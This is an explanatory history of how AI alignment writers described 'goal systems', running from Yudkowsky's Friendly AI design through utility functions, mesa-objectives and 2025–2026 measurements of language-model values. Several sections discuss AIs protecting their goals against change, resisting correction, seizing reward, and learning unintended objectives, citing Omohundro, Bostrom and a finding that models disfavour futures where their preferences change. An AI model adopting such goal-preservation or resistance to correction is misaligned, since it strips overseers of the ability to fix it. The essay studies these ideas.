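All of this depends on the AI believing that its programmers are informative, which it at first believes because they told it so. Yudkowsky called this circularity real but not fatal. The AI can test the programmers' reliability by checking how often their statements turn out to be true. But if it has an independent reason to distrust them, their reassurances won't help, since untrustworthy programmers would also claim to be trustworthy.

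Even a small suspicion about the programmers can make their statement much weaker evidence. In the example above, suppose the AI thinks there is a 1% chance that they would call the action unFriendly 90% of the time, whether or not it was. Their statement then raises the AI's confidence that the action is unFriendly from 10% to about 92%, instead of 99.9%. If the AI puts that chance at 10%, its confidence rises to only about 53%.

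Programmers' honest mistakes do limited damage if they are independent, because the AI can use one thing it was taught to check another. A deliberate lie is worse, because the same motive could have affected everything the programmers said and the code they wrote. Yudkowsky called the result a "philosophical crisis". He hoped that causal validity would help, because an AI that rejected human judgement as fundamentally wrong would also have to reject its own human-made design and explain where a better morality could come from. This argument gives the AI neither a rival purpose nor a reason to keep Friendliness. He hoped that in the worst case every desirability would fall to zero and the AI would shut itself down, as its programmers had prepared it to do.

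### Goertzel and the drifting goal

Ben Goertzel doubted that an AI's idea of Friendliness would survive long enough for such a crisis to matter. In *Novamente goal system*, Goertzel (2002) described his plans for Novamente, an AI he and his colleagues were developing. It would have a goal called MaximizeFriendliness, though its goals did not naturally form a hierarchy. To approximate Yudkowsky's design, the programmers would keep that goal constantly active and encourage the system to represent its other goals as versions of it.

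He worried that small errors would accumulate. An AI could revise itself to stay Friendly but become slightly worse at judging what is Friendly, then use that weaker judgement to guide the next revision. To illustrate, if each revision kept 99.9% of the concept's accuracy and nothing corrected the losses, only about 37% would be left after 1,000 revisions. Goertzel did not think that adding a goal of keeping the concept fixed would solve this. In Novamente, a concept gets its meaning from its links to a huge number of others, so the part labelled "Friendliness" could stay the same while its meaning changed. He thought continued contact with friendly humans might be the only way to keep the meaning stable, as people in a shared culture keep their concepts roughly aligned, but he did not claim that this would be enough.

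The argument continued in May, in an SL4 thread called "supergoal stability". Goertzel compared goal systems to the weather, whose stability scientists had misjudged until Edward Lorenz's work on chaos became well known. He thought the real study of goal stability would have to wait for AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees. Yudkowsky objected that a Friendly AI, unlike the weather, would be a mind trying to improve itself, and that anyone who saw only random drift would miss "the forces that make it more than random drift".

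Errors accumulate only if nothing corrects them, so Yudkowsky was right that a self-correcting AI need not drift. But the kind of error Goertzel described affects the AI's ability to recognise errors, and calling the AI a mind does not rule that out. The AI would need a check that did not depend on its damaged judgement. *Creating Friendly AI* included one such check, feedback from the programmers, which is not very different from the human contact Goertzel described.

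In an essay on AI morality that month, Goertzel (2002) made a more specific objection. He rated the risk of failure under self-modification "extremely high", and thought Yudkowsky rated it fairly low. In Goertzel's theory of mind, more abstract concepts naturally sit above more concrete ones, and being good to humans is quite concrete. He therefore expected an AI that started with it at the top to overturn that ordering. He preferred to build in abstract values, such as creating new patterns and preserving valuable old ones, and to teach the AI about life, happiness and kindness to humans through experience.

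Yudkowsky (2002), in *Ben's Thoughts on AI Morality*, replied that Goertzel had confused two kinds of hierarchy. One category can be more abstract than another without being the goal that the other serves. He thought goals usually involve categories of middling abstraction, which people find easiest to picture and act on ("chair" rather than "furniture"). He also thought even a very abstract idea of Friendliness could be stable if known examples tied it to concrete things and the AI kept getting feedback on it, perhaps just from a programmer pressing a yes/no button.

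Neither had an AI to test these intuitions on, as Goertzel repeatedly pointed out. Even if his theory is correct, an AI built to his proposal could preserve its love of new patterns through every revision and still lose the lesson about being kind to humans, which is the part that people most need it to keep. Goertzel (2008) returned to the problem in a speculative paper on preserving goals and warned readers not to think he had proved anything. He was still working on it in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024).

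### Hibbard's alternative

Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher in Wisconsin, wanted to replace the goal system with reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns to repeat behaviour that brings reward. In December 2002 he argued that human happiness should reinforce the behaviour of superintelligent machines and unhappiness should discourage it. Planning would emerge from learning, because a machine must model the world to work out which past actions led to a later reward.

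Yudkowsky answered that such a system would "flash-freeze" itself once it could edit its own code. The AI would judge every possible change by its current goals, so it would delete the reinforcement machinery that changes them, as in the three-supergoal example. This argument applies to a system that uses reward to form goals and then pursues those goals. A system whose goal is future reward would want to keep the machinery, although it might also want to control whatever triggers it. Yudkowsky also asked what would happen if "happiness" turned out not to be what people really wanted, a question that applies to both kinds of system.

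Hibbard (2003) criticized Yudkowsky's own design in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*. He objected that the institute's guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them rigorously, leaving their meanings to the programmers or the AI. He also argued that only a superintelligence could know people well enough to separate the layers of their minds, so a young AI could not use the final definition of Friendliness, and its builders could teach it whatever they liked in the meantime.

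Yudkowsky conceded much of this the next day. "CFAI [*Creating Friendly AI*] is confessedly incomplete," he wrote. A finished theory would have to describe everything in terms of physical things, the AI's sensory information, and computations it knew how to perform. It would also have to specify how to teach the AI. He did not think a young AI should act in the outside world at all, but if it had to, it might as well do what the programmer said.

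Yudkowsky conceded nothing on Bayesian reasoning. Hibbard had called it important but insufficient for intelligence, which he said also needed sensory experience and reinforcement learning. Yudkowsky compared non-Bayesian reasoning to a perpetual motion machine and said that reinforcement emerges from Bayesian reasoning. Hibbard had not proposed abandoning Bayes' theorem, so this doesn't answer his objection. The theorem shows how evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis, but a working AI also needs a way to come up with hypotheses and do the calculations in a reasonable time.

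Their largest disagreement was political. Hibbard expected the most powerful AIs to run on $5 billion computers owned by wealthy organisations, not on researchers' $5,000 machines. Corporations would give these AIs the goal of profit, and governments the goal of political and military power. He thought only a public movement and enforceable regulation could make these organisations protect everyone else. Yudkowsky replied that "there is nothing to fight over". He thought that anyone able to give an AI a chosen set of values could give it a fair and representative set, and that anyone without that ability would destroy the world by accident. He found it hard to believe that someone who truly understood the problem would use that knowledge for something "so small and mean".

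That last step is the weakest part of his reply. People who know how to give an AI fair values may not want to, and Hibbard's concern was about what the owners would want. Yudkowsky's position makes more sense if one expects a single AI to improve itself very quickly, leaving little time for politics and making technical error the main danger. Goertzel thought that Hibbard and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about how fast this transition would be. If AI develops gradually, organisations will have years to shape it to their own interests, as Hibbard feared.

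Hibbard also objected that the guidelines from Yudkowsky's institute tried to control the AI's reflective thoughts, when they should have ensured safety through its values. He wanted young AIs to have well-adjusted teachers, whom the public would monitor and screen as carefully as people who control major weapons.

### The tiny smiling faces

In June 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that quoted a 2001 journal article by Hibbard. Hibbard had proposed building simple machines that learned to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then hard-wiring the result into more intelligent machines as their emotional values. Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence with such values would fill the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces".

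Hibbard considered this absurd. A superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than any person could, so a tiny drawing would not fool it. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would not be making a mistake by its own standards. Early on, it could not make molecular smiley faces, so nobody would have had occasion to teach it that they didn't count. Once it was powerful enough to make them, it would be too late, because the vast number of smiling faces would outweigh the programmers' frowns.

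Yudkowsky's fuller explanation distinguished between telling things apart and classifying them. Suppose an AI is trained on three human smiles, marked as good, and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, marked as bad. "Human smiles are good" fits all fifteen examples, and so does "anything shaped like a smile is good". The two rules give different answers only when the AI sees a drawing of a smiley face. A superintelligence could easily tell the drawing from a person, but it would still not know which rule to follow. His other example was a US Army neural network that, as he told it, was meant to find camouflaged tanks but learned to separate cloudy days from sunny ones. Even a vastly larger network would have learned the same thing from the same photographs.

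In his reply to Yudkowsky on 15 June, Hibbard called it inconsistent to imagine an AI clever enough to rule the world but unable to tell a smiley face from a human. He argued that people agree almost unanimously about what a human is, and that an AI would learn to classify things as they do if agreement with humans reinforced its learning. He had already proposed this in a 2004 paper, in which one set of processes would learn to recognise humans and their happiness, and another would learn how to behave. The people the AI currently recognised as human would reinforce the first set by agreeing with it. Hibbard now repudiated hard-wired recognition and said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 article, though he was not sure it would inevitably fail.

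The new design answers part of the objection, because it gives the AI a reason to use what it learns about human opinion. Yudkowsky thought the same problem would recur, since the AI might instead fill space with tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard again replied that intelligence would bring the AI's classifications into line with those of humans. But the AI decides whose agreement counts by using the same classifications that the agreement is supposed to correct. If it starts with a wrong idea of what a human is, it can accept agreement from things that aren't human as confirmation. Yudkowsky's example shows how this could happen, but it doesn't show that it would happen in every such system.

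Robin Lee Powell, who joined the argument over Yudkowsky's draft, objected that even an AI that never mistook anything else for a human could find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard answered that the AI should value long-term life satisfaction, which people recognise in those who have love, meaningful work and good conversation. Powell replied that permanent pleasure would *be* long-term satisfaction, and that an AI that cared only about making people happy would have no separate reason to respect what they said they wanted.

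The argument about classification also applies to external reference semantics. A programmer's statements about which actions are Friendly fit many different ideas of Friendliness, just as the fifteen pictures fit two rules. When two ideas fit equally well, an AI using Bayes' theorem can favor one only if it gave that one a higher probability beforehand, so the programmers would have to get those prior probabilities right as well. Yudkowsky made the same point about Hibbard's AI when he said that the missing information had to be in its "prior state".

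By 2006 Yudkowsky no longer defended the 2001 design. He told Hibbard that *Creating Friendly AI* was "a legitimate example of what not to do", and that he could think of no positive proposal in it that he would still call correct, except perhaps a standard result about the value of information, though he stood by some of its criticisms of other methods. When he announced the draft chapter, he had called it the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked people to redirect their links from the old book.

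## How utility functions, objectives and values replaced the term (2004–2026)

For several years writers used the old and new terms side by side. Yudkowsky (2004) used both on a single page of *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He wrote that Friendly AI required "a well-specified abstract invariant in a self-modifying goal system", which meant a purpose that stays the same while the AI rewrites the machinery around it. A few lines later he warned that an AI trained to make humans smile "may acquire a utility function" that it could satisfy by covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Here "goal system" referred to the machinery and "utility function" to whatever the AI ended up aiming at, even if nobody had chosen it.

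Yudkowsky thought that keeping the invariant stable was fairly straightforward in theory, and that the hard part was designing one that would not wipe out humanity. Under his new proposal, the AI would aim at humanity's "volition". If Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, giving him box A respects his decision but not his volition, which is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be, and act where those wishes agreed. If those wishes were too contradictory or unpredictable, a young AI would leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down.

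As in the 2001 design, the AI would aim at something its programmers had not fully described. But Yudkowsky now separated the aim from the theory of how to build an AI that pursues it, whereas "goal system" had covered both. He compared the difference to that between explaining why you want to fly to London and explaining a Boeing 747.

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, an essay from 2007, he called supergoals "terminal values" and subgoals "instrumental values". He described an ideal decision system with four parts:

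- a list of possible outcomes, such as "sister lives" and "sister dies"
- a list of actions, such as giving her penicillin or withholding it
- a utility function, which gives each outcome a number (here 1 and 0)
- a conditional probability function, which gives the chance of each outcome after each action

If penicillin raises the sister's chance of survival from 30% to 90%, giving it has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and withholding it has an expected utility of 0.3.

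The 2007 version uses the same calculation as the 2001 formula but defines its terms more strictly. In *Creating Friendly AI*, outcomes, subgoals and actions all had "desirability". In the 2007 version, only outcomes have utility and only actions have expected utility, and confusing the two is an error, like mixing incompatible types of data in a program. Yudkowsky used this distinction to answer a philosopher who holds that everyone is selfish. Given the example of a mother who dies saving her son, the philosopher replies that she must have valued that choice most. Yudkowsky answers that her action had the highest expected utility, but the outcome she valued was her son's survival, not her own state of mind.

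Instrumental values drop out of this system, as subgoals had dropped out of the 2001 formula. Yudkowsky again considered them only a shortcut for planning. For example, someone who wants to drive to a shop needs to get into the car, but would not rip off the door with a steam shovel to do it. He still wrote of "the human goal system", and thought that this system mixed up terminal and instrumental values.

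### The theorem behind the function

Yudkowsky had offered the 2001 formula as a standard that a real mind could only approximate. Later writers gave the utility function a more central role, partly because of a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns an agent choosing between gambles, and has four conditions:

1. The agent can compare any two gambles, even if it finds them equally good.
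2. Its preferences do not go in circles.
3. If it prefers A to B and B to C, there is some gamble between A and C that it finds exactly as good as B.
4. If it prefers one gamble to another, it still does when both are mixed with the same chance of some third result.

An agent that meets these conditions chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function. The third condition also gives a way to assign the utilities. Suppose A has a utility of 1 and C has a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between B and a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, then B has a utility of 0.7. The values for A and C are arbitrary, but B's position between them shows how much risk of C the agent will accept for a chance at A.

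The theorem derives numbers from an agent's preferences. It doesn't imply that the agent contains those numbers, and it doesn't limit what the agent can prefer.

Steve Omohundro, an American AI researcher, expected advanced AIs to go further and store their utility functions explicitly. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that self-improving systems would clarify their goals and "represent them as economic utility functions". He gave his reasons in a March 2008 talk, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). An AI that wants to play both chess and checkers needs a way to weigh one against the other. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep travelling without becoming better off. And an AI that rewrites itself must know exactly what its goals are, because a bad modification might make an AI that loves books want to burn them.

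The travel example shows that circular preferences can be wasteful, but an AI could notice the loop and stay put without writing down a complete utility function. Self-modification is a better reason to write one down, because an AI can't check that its successor has the same goals unless it can identify them.

Omohundro also expected almost every such AI to protect its utility function from change. He allowed for a few exceptions, such as an AI that adds a desire for retribution to its goals to deter attacks. *Creating Friendly AI* had treated resistance to correction as a fault that good design could prevent, but Omohundro considered it the normal result of having goals, whether the AI used neural networks, theorem provers or anything else.

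### Final goals, and the survival of "goal system"

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) called an agent's tendency to protect its final goals "goal-content integrity". He too allowed for exceptions, such as an agent that adopts the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it.

"Final goals" replaced the "fundamental values" of Bostrom's 1999 posts. The paper also returned to the old dispute about whether intelligence leads to morality. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. He argued that the thesis could be true even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, because a very intelligent agent might lack a faculty needed to fully understand them.

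In the same paper, Bostrom used "utility function" as well as "goal system", his term for what designers would have to engineer to make an AI pursue a particular goal. In the third footnote of *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm of the Singularity Institute defined a goal system as a future AI's goal architecture "realized by a utility function that encodes value for states of affairs". They excluded the reinforcement learners of the time, whose only goal was to maximise reward and which might therefore seize control of the reward. Elsewhere in the chapter, they discussed programming a goal system to maximise pleasure, which might lead an AI to fill its surroundings with tiny minds repeating one pleasant experience.

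The *Utility* entry on an AI alignment wiki, last edited in December 2015, did not mention a goal system. "Utility" was defined as a goal held by an artificial agent, and only by one that has probabilistic beliefs and can measure how much better one outcome is than another. The word did not imply moral approval, so for an AI that wants paperclips, more paperclips means more utility. According to the entry, humans are too inconsistent to have utilities in this sense, and the wiki used "value" for what they want or should want.

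Goertzel, who was still designing an architecture, kept writing about goal systems. *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent* (2010) describes an AI with a separate GoalEvaluator, which judges how well each possible future would fulfil the AI's goal. Other parts search for better programs and adopt the one most likely to succeed by that standard. Goertzel conjectured that if the goal included preserving this arrangement, one could prove that the AI would keep its goals while improving itself. The proof would assume that the GoalEvaluator worked correctly and that nobody tampered with the hardware. He thought it would be harder to build a GoalEvaluator that could adapt the goals to a changing world without losing their spirit.

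*Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Joel Pitt, 2012) recommended explicit top goals from which an AI would derive its subgoals. This brought Goertzel closer to Yudkowsky's design, since he had said in 2002 that the goals in his own system did not naturally form a hierarchy. But he and Pitt wanted explicit goals to govern only a "significant percentage" of the AI's activity, and warned that other processes could make it act against those goals.

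### What a utility function leaves out

That warning concerns how an AI stores and uses its goals, which a utility function cannot describe. The function ranks outcomes, but it doesn't specify where the AI stores the ranking, which processes use it, or how the AI finds subgoals without examining every possible future. Two AIs with the same utility function could fail in different ways, because one doesn't update its subgoals and the other makes poor predictions.

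Nor does a utility function include a way to correct itself. One could reproduce part of external reference semantics by giving the AI several candidate functions, U₁, U₂ and so on, with a probability for each. The value of an outcome o would then be

U(o) = p₁U₁(o) + p₂U₂(o) + …

and what the programmers say could change the probabilities. But the AI would still need a rule for what counts as evidence about the candidates, and that rule is not part of any of them. Yudkowsky's 2001 account of programmers' statements, shapers and anchors was an attempt to supply one.

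These writers gave reasons for using utility functions, but not for abandoning "goal system". Yudkowsky wanted to prevent confusion between means and ends, and Omohundro thought rational agents would converge on utility functions. Other possible reasons are inferences from what they wrote. Economists already used utility functions, while the fullest account of a goal system was in a book that its author had disowned. The subject was also changing, as Omohundro and Bostrom wanted to predict the behaviour of AIs whose designs nobody yet knew, which is easier with a description that leaves out an AI's parts.

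### Training objectives and learned goals

Machine learning separated the goal that programmers write from the one that an AI pursues. Programmers write a training objective, which is a formula for scoring a neural network's outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, often billions of them, to improve the score. In reinforcement learning, the score comes from rewards. The programmers don't write a list of supergoals into the network, and it can run without receiving any reward once training is over.

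Suppose programmers reward a network for reaching the exit of a maze, and the exit in every training maze is green. The network may learn to head for exits or for green things, since both earn full reward in training. In a maze with a red exit and a green chair, it may then go to the chair, just as Yudkowsky's imagined AI could learn to value anything shaped like a smile.

In 2019 the AI researcher Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced terms for this difference in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. They considered trained networks that themselves search for actions that score well by some internal standard. They called that standard the "mesa-objective", and the objective used in training the "base objective". Getting the two to match was "inner alignment". Choosing a base objective that captured what the programmers wanted was a separate problem, "outer alignment". The paper's analysis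 was theoretical and did not establish how often training would produce such networks.

The same distinction applies to language models. Their developers often train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and use its scores to train the language model. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues cautioned against confusing those scores with the language model's own values, which researchers have to find by testing the language model itself.

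### Measuring the values of language models

Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeated the questions with the options in the opposite order, then fitted a utility to each outcome. Their method treats utility as a random quantity with a mean μ and a variance σ², so that the probability of choosing x over y is

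P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

Larger models gave more consistent answers. In the largest, preferences formed a circle, like those among Omohundro's three cities, in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. Larger models' utilities for gambles were also closer to the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability, as the theorem requires. To test for something like subgoals, the researchers described situations that could lead to good or bad endings. The larger the model, the more closely the value it gave a situation matched the value of the endings it could lead to. This pattern disappeared when the researchers gave the endings unrealistic probabilities.

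Developers probably did not intend some of these preferences. The researchers calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, based on the numbers of lives to which it gave equal utility. Larger models also gave lower utility to futures in which their own preferences, especially the strongest ones, had reversed. This resembles goal-content integrity, but it was a stated preference, and the researchers did not claim that the models actively resisted change.

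"Utility Engineering" (2025) concluded that value systems had emerged in the language models it studied. It also reported that the models' utilities could be predicted from their internal activity, which shows that the networks contain this information but not that it determines the models' choices. In open-ended questions, the largest models picked the outcome with the highest utility just over 60% of the time.

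In *Incoherent Values*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether such preferences hold up when the options change slightly. They took 100 outcomes from the earlier study and made a seven-step "ladder" from each, with three worse versions and three better ones. A model that prefers an outcome to some alternative should still prefer it when the outcome is improved. They compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each, which gave 3,000 preference curves for each of 16 model set-ups. On average, only 59.5% of the curves never fell as the outcome improved, although the models ranked the steps correctly about 97% of the time when they compared them directly.

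Coherence did not rise steadily with size either. With reasoning switched off, 25.3% of GPT-5.4 Nano's curves never fell, compared with 54.1% of Mini's and 41.3% of the full model's. Reasoning raised these figures to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%.

This test is strict, because one small dip makes the whole curve fail. It can also be too lenient, because a model that chose the same option at every step would pass. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1%, but its average curve was nearly flat. The results show that a utility function can fit one set of answers well and fail on slightly different questions. The models may still have preferences, since an outcome's position on its ladder helped to predict whether a model would choose it.

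Preferences might also affect only the answers models give when asked to choose. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. The models were then given writing and translation tasks and told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. Judges who did not know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time, which was indistinguishable from chance.

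The models could do better work when told to, as direct appeals for more effort won 76.8% of comparisons. When the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, the work was worse than with no promise. The models might not have believed in the sponsor, or might not treat such offers as a reason to try harder. Either way, the utilities that described their choices did not act as incentives here. A goal system in the 2001 sense has to connect what an AI values to what it does, and answers to forced choices do not establish that connection. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) similarly argues that behavioural tests in general indicate only how well a formal model fits a system.

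### Goal-models and written values

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has questioned whether utility functions are the right way to describe goals. In *On Goal-Models* (2026), he proposed that an intelligent agent has a model of how it wants the world to be (a goal-model), similar to its model of how the world is. He called utility functions "global but shallow" because they can score any possible world but usually depend on simple features. He described goal-models as "local but deep". For example, an architect may have a detailed idea of how the parts of a cathedral should fit together without being able to score every other cathedral, or to choose between a 60% chance of one and a 40% chance of another.

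Ngo compared such an agent to a rocket that keeps correcting its course towards its target without calculating how bad each possible miss would be. This works best close to the goal, but a student who wants to run a large company must first choose between careers. Ngo suggested that people make such choices by trying to stay consistent with their idea of who they are.

Goal-models restore some of the internal structure that utility functions leave out. One reader of *On Goal-Models* returned to the old term, writing that a goal-model could explain how "various parts of your goal system relate to each other". That might help an agent repair its values after discovering that something they depended on does not exist. But Ngo called the idea "fairly inchoate", and it has no equivalent of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, so an agent choosing between risky plans still needs some way to compare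 them.

AI companies mostly write about values and behaviour. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's "intentions for Claude's values and behavior", where Claude is the company's language model. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was moving from a simple list of principles towards teaching the model why it should act in certain ways, so that it could use judgement in new situations. Yudkowsky had wanted to give his AI the reasons behind its goals for much the same purpose, though the similarity doesn't show that he influenced Anthropic. Anthropic can train a model on its explanations, but tests like those above are needed to find out whether the model acquires the intended values.

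"Objectives" in these documents can also mean the company's own aims. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave and, under the heading "No other objectives", commits the company to optimising responses to benefit users and not for revenue. In a March 2026 explanation of its approach to the Spec, OpenAI said it did not train models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".
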